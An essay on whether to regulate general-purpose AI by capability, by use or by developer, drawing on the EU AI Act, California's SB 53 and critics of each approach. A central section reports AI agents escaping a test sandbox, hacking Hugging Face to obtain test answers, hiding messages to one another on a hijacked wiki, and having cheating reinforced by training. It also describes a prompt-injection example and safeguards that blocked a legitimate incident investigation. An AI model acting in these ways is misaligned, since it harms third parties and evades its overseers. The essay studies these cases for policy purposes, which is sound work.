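# Regulating general-purpose AI by capability rather than by use

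## What an AI rule can attach to: a use, a model or a developer

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are a familiar example, since the same model can answer homework questions, write computer code and summarise contracts. Older AI software mostly did one job, and lawmakers could write rules for that job. With general-purpose models, they can still regulate particular uses, such as deciding who gets a loan; but they can also regulate a model because of what it can do, whatever it is used for; or regulate the company that develops it. The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, starts from the model but adds duties for companies with high revenue.

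### From developer to deployer

A developer is a company that trains a model and makes it available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody, often a software firm, adds further components such as a user interface. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, gives the example of Copilot, a tool that helps programmers write code. OpenAI developed GPT-3, the language model from which Copilot descends, and GitHub built the resulting model into software. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an insurer whose programmers write code with Copilot. Somebody who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer under the definitions in *Article 3* of the Act.

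A developer can hand over the model itself, for example as a download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers. The choice affects what anyone further along the chain can find out about the model. Engler points out that a firm that has the model can remove parts, alter it and test it in almost any way it likes. A firm with API access can do much less, and it pays by the amount of data it sends, which discourages extensive testing.

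The EU AI Act uses the term "provider" where this report uses "developer", and "provider" is broader. It covers anyone who develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. OpenAI would be the provider of a model and GitHub the provider of a system. The Act calls a firm that builds a system on a model a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or someone else's. One company can hold several of these roles.

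### What triggers a rule, what it requires and who must comply

Debates about AI law often conflate what brings a model, a use or a company under a rule (the trigger), what the rule then requires (the duty), and who has to meet that duty.

AI rules differ most visibly in what triggers them. A use-based rule applies because of what someone uses an AI system for. A capability-based rule applies because of what a model can do, or some measurable proxy for that, regardless of use. A developer-based rule applies because of a feature of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes use-based, model-based and entity-based regulation. It favours the last, and separates a rule's trigger from its substance.

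A rule triggered by a model can also regulate the company that develops it. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But its duties extend well beyond that model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists among them an enterprise-wide framework for catastrophic risk, which must cover how the company secures the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and how it governs its own staff's use of its models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also lists protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 has a second trigger based on the company's revenue, which imposes additional duties on developers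 with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue.

A rule can also apply to a developer but impose duties for each of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a rule that would cover a company based on its spending on AI research and require it to publish an up-to-date description of how each model it offers the public should behave.

What triggers a rule is separate from who must comply with it. A rule triggered by use can also bind developers. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI systems that make decisions with a material impact on a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers and distributors as well as deployers. A duty on developers can also exist mainly for the benefit of others. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of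 general-purpose models to give information and documentation to the firms that build on them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The party responsible for complying can also change after a product is on the market. A deployer may take on the provider's duties if it changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk under the AI Act, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy. The threshold is higher for models, where a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, its duties cover only the modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

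An objection may apply to only one part of a rule. Someone who thinks that counting arithmetic operations is a poor way to identify dangerous models is objecting to the trigger, and may still want developers to test their models and guard the weights. A small bank that complains about paperwork may accept both the trigger and the duty but think that the developer should do the work.

### Capability, its stand-ins and risk

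Capability is what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or explaining how to synthesise a chemical. It can't be read directly off a model, so lawmakers rely on proxies. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the developer used to train the model. This measures an input to training rather than the quality of the result. Test scores are a closer measure, but only for the tasks in the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise compute thresholds at length, accept that the law uses proxies all the time and don't object to that in itself, but they argue that compute is a poor one.

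The number of users is a proxy for a model's reach rather than its capability, since a mediocre model can have many users. European negotiators treated the two separately in a November 2023 draft, which the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) reproduces. Under the draft, a model trained with compute above a threshold would be presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would be presumed to have a significant impact on the market.

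Capability is also less fixed than the word suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the same model does better on many tasks when it can use more inference compute, the computation used to produce answers after training. Companies also combine several models with other software into systems that can do things none of the models can do alone.

Risk differs from capability. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Both depend on what a model can do, but also on who uses it, for what, and behind which safeguards. A capable model can therefore pose little risk, and Engler objects that rules for general-purpose models would cover even an image generator adapted to recommend clothes. Software with hardly any capability can also do serious harm. COMPAS, a program that American courts and probation officers used to estimate whether a defendant would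 reoffend, was mainly a statistical regression, a formula fitted to past cases, and used six variables for its general score. No capability threshold would have covered it, yet Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, recall that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants. A capability-based rule therefore also rests on the premise that above some level of capability the danger is great enough, across uses that nobody can list beforehand, to justify duties in advance.

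The term "systemic risk" can be confusing because the AI Act and financial supervisors use it differently. The Act's legal class for the most capable models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". There, the term means a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Financial supervisors use it for the danger that trouble at one firm or in one market will spread through the financial system. "Financial instability" is a less ambiguous name for that danger.

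### How the AI Act came to contain both kinds of rule

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses. It banned a few practices and put demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems. As in existing EU product-safety law, a system's risk category depended on its intended purpose. The Commission's *AI Act* page now lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as one high-risk use. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Boine and Rolnick point out that this was already a gap when the text appeared, since GPT-3 had come out in June 2020 and had no intended purpose. They attribute the gap to path dependence, because the Commission had settled on its approach in a White Paper of February 2020 and kept to it.

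The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU under a presidency that rotates every six months, first responded by proposing to leave general-purpose systems out. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed that such a system should not count as having an intended purpose, so that putting it on the market would not "as such" trigger any duty (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). Anyone who then specified a purpose for the system and marketed it for that purpose would count as the provider. The reason, according to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2021), was that a general-purpose system might end up inside another product, and its original provider might have little or no influence over whether that product complied.

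The French presidency reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes its draft, which imposed some of the duties on general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems. The duties still depended on use, but a possible use was now enough. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Council adopted its common position, which included an article on general-purpose systems.

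ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites this figure in explaining why legislators reopened the question. The European Parliament had not yet voted, and its June 2023 position went further than the Council's. It set requirements for "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose models, that applied even before anyone built the models into a system. This moved the trigger for regulation from the use to the model.

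France, Germany and Italy resisted. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes their joint paper of November 2023 as saying that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They still proposed codes of conduct for the models, at first without sanctions. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that members of the Parliament had meanwhile walked out of a meeting with the governments' representatives over the deadlock.

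The two sides reached a deal in the final round of talks, from 6 to 8 December 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) summarises the deal's separate provisions for general-purpose models. The provisions set documentation duties for all such models and further duties for the most capable, with an initial compute threshold of 10^25 operations. That threshold was higher than the Parliament had first wanted and lower than the governments' 10^26. The deal kept the rules on uses, and when a general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system, the duties for models and for systems both apply. Boine and Rolnick, writing shortly before the deal, compared adding such provisions to a law built around intended purposes to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

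The added rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, ahead of much of the original law. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due a year later, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### A bank, a model and a loan application

Suppose a bank buys API access to a general-purpose model from an outside developer, and the bank's own engineers use it to build an assistant for processing loan applications. The bank therefore both builds and deploys the system. The assistant reads each application with the payslips and account statements, then sorts the applications into those that look sound, those that a loan officer should examine and those that it recommends refusing. The developer never sees how the bank reaches a decision, while the bank has no access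 to the model's weights and knows only what the developer chooses, or is required, to disclose about the training.

How a use-based rule applies to the assistant depends on whether the assistant affects who gets credit, whether the applicants are private individuals or companies, and how much the loan officers rely on its recommendations. Those facts would stay the same if the bank replaced the model with a simple regression, but they would change if the bank used the same model to write advertisements.

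A capability-based rule would depend on facts about the model, such as how much compute was used to train it, how it performs on tests, and how it compares with the most advanced models on the market. These facts are the same whoever the customer is. A developer-based rule would depend on facts about the developer, such as its revenue or annual research spending, which are the same even if the customer buys access only to the developer's smallest and oldest model.

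## The case for regulating capability

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first made the case in July 2023, a month after the European Parliament voted for rules on foundation models. It defined "frontier AI models" as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such a model might, for example, evade human control or help an amateur make a chemical weapon. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked for companies that would have to comply with rules on these models, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

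The paper focused on future models and said that those then in use did not yet appear to be that dangerous. Dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models can spread quickly to people beyond any regulator's reach. Most proposals at the time regulated AI by the context of its use, and the paper argued that sector-specific rules would probably leave some of the most severe risks uncovered. It recommended safety standards for developers, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers, possibly including licensing.

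That reasoning, with what other advocates have added since, comes down to five premises:

1. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.
2. Some harm arises before or outside any regulated use.
3. The developer can find and correct faults that users cannot see.
4. One fault in a widely used model reaches every product built on it.
5. Checks before release can prevent harm that later penalties cannot undo.

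### Uses that nobody can list

Jérémie Harris argued for the first premise in testimony to the Canadian parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, which people will apply to health care today, space exploration tomorrow and software engineering the day after. He compared regulating each application in turn to a losing game of whac-a-mole.

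New uses also appear after release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users discovered they could get better answers from a language model by telling it to reason step by step. Firms can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to other software. A list of uses that was complete at release might be out of date within months.

However, legislators may not need to list every use if the dangerous ones are few and well known. The AI Act names a limited number of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and leaves most others alone. General law covers some of those, since fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a model.

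Regulating use works well when the user is a bank, which has a supervisor and can lose its licence, but badly when the user is a criminal group writing malware, which will ignore requirements such as impact assessments. Anderljung and colleagues argue that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are much harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical sectors. Harris also limited the argument for regulating capability to "the more extreme" risks and wanted rules on applications for the rest. The first premise therefore matters most for severe misuse by people no supervisor can reach. It adds little for the bank's loan assistant, whose use is known from the start.

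### Harm outside any regulated use

A model can cause harm before anyone puts it to a regulated use, while its developer is training it or using it internally. Harm can also come from thieves who copy the weights, possibly before release, or from users whom no sector regulator supervises. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build but far less to run, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one.

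One objection is that ordinary law already covers much of this, since hacking and theft are crimes and a company that carelessly harms somebody can be sued. An incident in July 2026 tested both the premise and this objection.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, had broken into part of its production systems. The agent had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, fixed the vulnerabilities and informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind the attack.

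Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way. But the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

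OpenAI had missed earlier signs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which they were supposed to do. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of those messages. They had the affected service repaired, and testing resumed. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI made the connection the next day.

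The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Still, the damage fell on a company that had no part in the test. Booth notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

### Which rules could have applied

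Rules on lending or hiring did not apply, because OpenAI was testing its own models and no customer was involved. Legislators could write a use-based rule for this activity, such as one on testing AI for cyberattacks. A sensible version would still have to take capability into account, because the tests are dangerous only if the model is good at attacking.

General law fits this incident awkwardly. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could be liable when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that negligence may fit better, because OpenAI chose to disable safeguards and run the models in an environment that turned out to be inadequately contained.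 In Britain, where the hacking law dates from 1990, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence. A negligence claim could compensate Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could not have brought one on 16 July because it did not yet know whom to sue.

Capability-based laws did not clearly apply either. California's SB 53, and similar laws in New York and Illinois that take effect in January 2027, require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that all three laws define the term the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its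 developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. California officials later said that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The threshold was a political choice. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after companies lobbied against the original.

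SB 53 does require large developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. But a developer that assesses this risk less thoroughly has less to send.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, but it is less clear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law think tank LawAI, explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and seems to count only physical damage to property. The Commission reads it more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act essentially covers models on the EU market, and it is uncertain how far it applies to a model that only its developer uses. LawAI considers the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol the more natural trigger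 for the duty to report. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no such duty.

The incident therefore supports the second premise, but it also shows that a capability-based rule can miss the same risks as a use-based one if its duties begin at release. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, criticized American policy on these grounds in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). The government had begun to insist on safety tests before new models went on sale, and according to a commentary in Lawfare, OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at its request. But this policy didn't cover models already in use inside the companies. Toner proposes running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on a company's best models, whether or not it plans to sell them. She compares this to the oversight of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens,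 where regulators check the work done inside the laboratory as well as what leaves it.

### Faults that only the developer can correct

Unlike its customers, the developer has the training records and can retrain the model. OpenAI used such records in its investigation and found that attempts at complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. It also found that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, which suggests that the agents had kept going because they were stuck. Neither Hugging Face nor a customer could have found this out from outside the company.

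But OpenAI worked it out only afterwards, and the victim had noticed the intrusion first. In another case that year, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Ordinary users find faults too. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

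So a developer that can find a fault may still fail to look for it or to tell the right people. This is a reason to make monitoring compulsory and let outsiders check it, but not to move the duty to somebody else, because no one else could have retrained OpenAI's models. OpenAI voluntarily brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, for an independent investigation. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require one. California may go further, as its Government Operations Agency recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment in November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

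Some faults, though, are visible only to the user. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. Hugging Face ended up using a model that it could run on its own computers. Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that is invisible during development. Some critics go further and deny that safety is a property of a model at all. In the loan example, the bank can check whether its assistant recommends refusing too many applicants from one neighbourhood, but the developer cannot, because it never sees the decisions.

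### One model in many products

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email. A stranger sends a message that looks harmless but contains instructions for the model to pass on the customer's private data, and the model may follow them. The weakness is in the model, so other products that let the same model read text from strangers may share it. If the developer makes the model more resistant, all of those products benefit. Otherwise, each company that knows about the problem has to find its own way around it.

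However, the same fault does more harm in some products than in others. The email assistant holds private correspondence, while Engler's example of an image generator that recommends clothes may have nothing worth stealing. Companies also add their own safeguards. A fault that reaches every product may therefore be serious in only a few, and the companies that make the products are often best placed to know which.

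The fourth premise is also a problematic justification for a capability-based rule in particular, because how far a fault spreads depends on the model's reach rather than its capability. The research model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was highly capable but was not part of any product. By itself, the premise supports a rule triggered by the number of users or dependent products. It supports a capability-based rule only to the extent that the most capable models are also the most widely used, or that their faults do more damage wherever they appear.

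The advantage of correcting a fault at the source also depends on how the developer supplies the model. A developer that sells API access can replace the model for all its customers, but if it has let people download the weights, the fault remains in each old copy until the user replaces it.

### Checks before release

Downloadable weights also provide the clearest example of harm that a penalty cannot undo. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The following month, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They later took their model offline, partly over safety concerns, but left the instructions for reproducing it online. These models were not dangerous in the way that a model that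 could help people make biological weapons would be. If such a model spread in the same way, neither a fine nor a recall would get it back.

The prospect of a penalty can also prevent harm by making companies more careful, but only about harms that they foresee and expect others to trace back to them. OpenAI did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could not trace it. For some harms, no company could pay the damages.

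Anderljung and colleagues admit that checks before release have limits, because it is nearly impossible to test a model exhaustively and models may behave differently in a test and in real use. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that developers discover some of what a model can do only after releasing it to a million people. They therefore also wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release if significant new information emerged.

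The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of dangerous capabilities, the kind that advocates of capability-based rules want. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Rules that require testing therefore also need to require that the tests be contained. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of high-risk systems, told Booth that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed off, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Operators of nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

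Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is an attempt to address this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices but requiring them to disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. This approach is reasonable when the duties are light, but it depends on companies reporting the incidents that everyone else is supposed to learn from.

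The fifth premise is thus strongest for harm that is severe and irreversible. A wrongly refused loan is usually neither. The bank can reconsider the application and compensate the applicant, so there is less need to stop the model before anyone uses it.

### What the argument supports

The five premises make a good case for some duties on the developers of very capable models. These developers should test for dangerous abilities in a properly contained environment, protect the weights from theft and monitor what their models do inside the company. They should also report serious failures, even when nobody has been hurt, and let outsiders check their work. The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to defend starting all of these duties only at release.

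Rules on use may still be needed alongside such duties, because a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still be part of a system that treats borrowers unfairly. Advocates mostly accept this. Harris told the Canadian parliament that the two approaches are "deeply complementary", and Anderljung and colleagues called their proposal one part of a broader set of policies. They left some dangerous AI, such as specialised models that search for toxic chemicals, to other rules. Whoever builds such a model knows its purpose, which makes a targeted rule easier to write.

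The premises also do not settle which models are capable enough to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it was unclear where to draw the line, and that their definition was too imprecise for a law. They suggested training compute as a starting point and mentioned 10^26 operations, the figure the California Legislature later adopted in *California SB 53* (2025). In that law, the Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The threshold may already be in the wrong place for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. According to LawAI, public information does not show whether the research model was above it. LawAI recommends that companies covered by SB 53 report incidents involving any of their foundation models, regardless of training compute.

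## The case for regulating use

A use-based rule doesn't have to specify how capable a model must be before it is regulated. It can cover a bank that unfairly refuses somebody a loan, whatever software the bank used.

People who prefer use-based rules disagree about much else. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* names two of them: Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer with a stake in several AI start-ups, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who tends to be sceptical of AI. Both criticised SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed duties on the developers of very large models. The governor vetoed it.

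### What the model doesn't know

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file.

Suppose a criminal asks a model to write an email that reminds an employee of an urgent deadline and tells them to open the attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails of this kind, tailored to a particular person. But the text of the email is harmless, and a colleague with a real deadline might send the same one. The harm comes from the attachment, which the criminal never gives the model. The developer could prevent this only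 by making the model refuse to write such emails for anyone, including the colleague. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work better because they check the harmful part, which the model isn't given.

Advocates of regulating use apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of a terrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. The context can also change after the developer finishes testing. A commentary in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when a regulator certified the system.

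Narayanan and Kapoor limited their claim mainly to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents and to attacks on the model itself. They also accepted that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

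Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations also leave developers with more to do than their title suggests. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may see hundreds of requests from one account, and can recognise a pattern that no single request reveals. The two proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also wanted outsiders to test what attackers could do with the newest models, because a developer has little incentive to discover an attack that it can't prevent. They wanted early warning, for example, of a model that could automate a complex cyberattack. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 combined several previously unknown software flaws. Nobody was misusing the models, so the argument about missing context does not help much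 with that case.

### The electric motor

Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, addressed liability by comparing a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held the motor's manufacturer liable for any harmful use, the manufacturer would either close or make motors too small to be useful. That might reduce the number of guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders. A regulator of blenders, by contrast, can work out how to make them safe. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in light rules for AI start-ups, similarly argues that the law punishes a person who hurts somebody with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers.

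The analogy fits the bank's loan assistant quite well. The developer doesn't set the bank's lending criteria, so it would make little sense to hold it responsible for every refusal. The law can also divide the responsibility. Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, developers and deployers share liability for discrimination in proportion to their fault. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), the developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology as intended and it materially influenced the decision. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discrimination. A developer with more bargaining power than a small bank therefore can't use their contract to pass on its share.

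But models differ from motors in three relevant ways. Even a model's developer discovers some of its abilities only after release, whereas an engineer can measure what a motor does before buying it. A model might also give an attacker expertise that is unavailable elsewhere, while a bomb maker can easily replace one motor with another. Finally, a model, unlike a motor, can leave its developer's systems on its own and break into another company's.

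Motor manufacturers are also responsible for their own mistakes. If bad insulation makes a motor catch fire, its manufacturer shares the fault with the blender company. Ng's analogy is therefore a good argument against making developers liable for every misuse, but a poor one against making them test and secure their models. The final version of SB 1047 was closer to a testing and security requirement. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer's failure to meet these duties had caused such harm, the attorney general could have sought damages.

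The firm that builds the product needs to understand the model it is buying in order to take responsibility for the product. Engler proposed in 2022 that a developer who wants to sell a model for high-risk uses, such as hiring or financial services, should have to hand over the model and documentation on its data and training. A bank that bought the model could then test it on as many old loan files as it liked and would bear full responsibility for the result. The rule would cover any pre-trained model that a firm wanted to use for a high-risk purpose, so legislators would not need to define general-purpose models.

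This would help the bank, but it would also put copies of the most capable models on the servers of many banks and hospitals, and a thief would need to steal only one copy. Engler conceded that the proposal does nothing about "proliferation harms", such as deepfakes and harassment, caused by people misusing models outside any commercial product. The proposal would probably make these harms slightly worse.

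### Regulators who know their sector

In a statement to a US Senate forum, published by the investment firm AI Fund, Ng listed outcomes that society might want from particular applications, such as underwriting software that doesn't discriminate and safe self-driving cars. Regulators in many sectors already pursue such outcomes. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, an American health-privacy law that predates the widespread use of algorithms in health care but still governs how AI tools handle patients' records. US bank examiners likewise have a framework for reviewing the models that banks use. An examiner who has inspected fifty lenders can tell when one refuses an unusual number of applicants, which a new AI agency would have to learn to do from scratch.

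However, separate rules for each sector can pile up. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht expects people in each field to see only their own part of the problem. Groups that fight scams will want rules on scams and trade unions will want rules on jobs, but few people will defend the benefits that these rules prevent. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and almost 150 that became law. Some of these bills concern "rogue" AI rather than uses.

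Leicht also points out that some harms don't come from any single product. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, as many people suspect, a review of the first iPhone would not have revealed it. Knowledge of the sector is also of limited help when the fault is in the model. A bank examiner who suspects such a fault has to rely on information from a developer the examiner may not supervise, and a hospital regulator may have to request the same information again.

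### Open models and free speech

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a particular reason to prefer use-based rules. They can't control what people do with the weights, and Ng noted in 2024 that there was no known way to stop people from training the safeguards out of a downloaded model. If developers are liable for what those people do next, their safest choice is to publish nothing. According to Computing and Society, the journalist Timothy Lee feared that SB 1047 would have this effect on companies like Facebook. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), expected that under such liability only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools. Having fewer open-weight models would also hurt research, because academics can study a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights.

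But nobody can recall published weights, as the spread of LLaMA showed, and that is also a reason to check a model before publication. Afterwards, authorities can punish only the people they manage to identify. A duty to test a model before publishing it is also much less of a burden than the blanket bans on open-weight models that Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia opposed in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). If a model fails the test, a developer that sells access can add filters or screen its customers, but one that planned to publish the weights may have to give up the release.

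One country's rules may also fail to keep such models out of circulation. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated roughly on par with the best public models of early 2026, as Truth on the Market reports. Even if an American law had stopped American developers from releasing a similar model, criminals could still have downloaded K3.

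Another objection, in the United States, is constitutional. Courts have held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others therefore warned the Commerce Department that courts might object to export controls on publishing weights. An article in Lawfare describes and rejects this argument. The comparison between weights and source code is doubtful, because programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Even if courts accepted the comparison, the First Amendment would mainly protect publication, and a duty to guard unpublished weights would not restrict anyone's speech.

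Use-based rules also raise free-speech concerns. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation*, FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objects to state bills that would dictate how people use AI to communicate. It considers AI a tool of expression like the printing press or the camera. A rule on what people may write with a chatbot arguably restricts speech more directly than a rule on how a company tests one.

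### Harm from simple software

Software can do serious harm without being very capable. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* mentions algorithms that underpay Uber drivers, send police to nonwhite neighbourhoods and falsely accuse migrants of welfare fraud. None of these tasks requires a frontier model, and neither did COMPAS's predictions about defendants.

An old general-purpose model poses the same problem. Suppose the bank saves money by running its loan assistant on the developer's cheapest model from three years ago. That model may misread more payslips than the newest one and leave applicants worse off, but a rule for the most capable models would no longer apply to it.

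Advocates of capability-based rules mostly concede this point, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal excludes software that does one narrow task, such as processing insurance claims. The point is a strong reason to have rules on uses, but it doesn't show that such rules are enough.

### Are use-based rules lighter?

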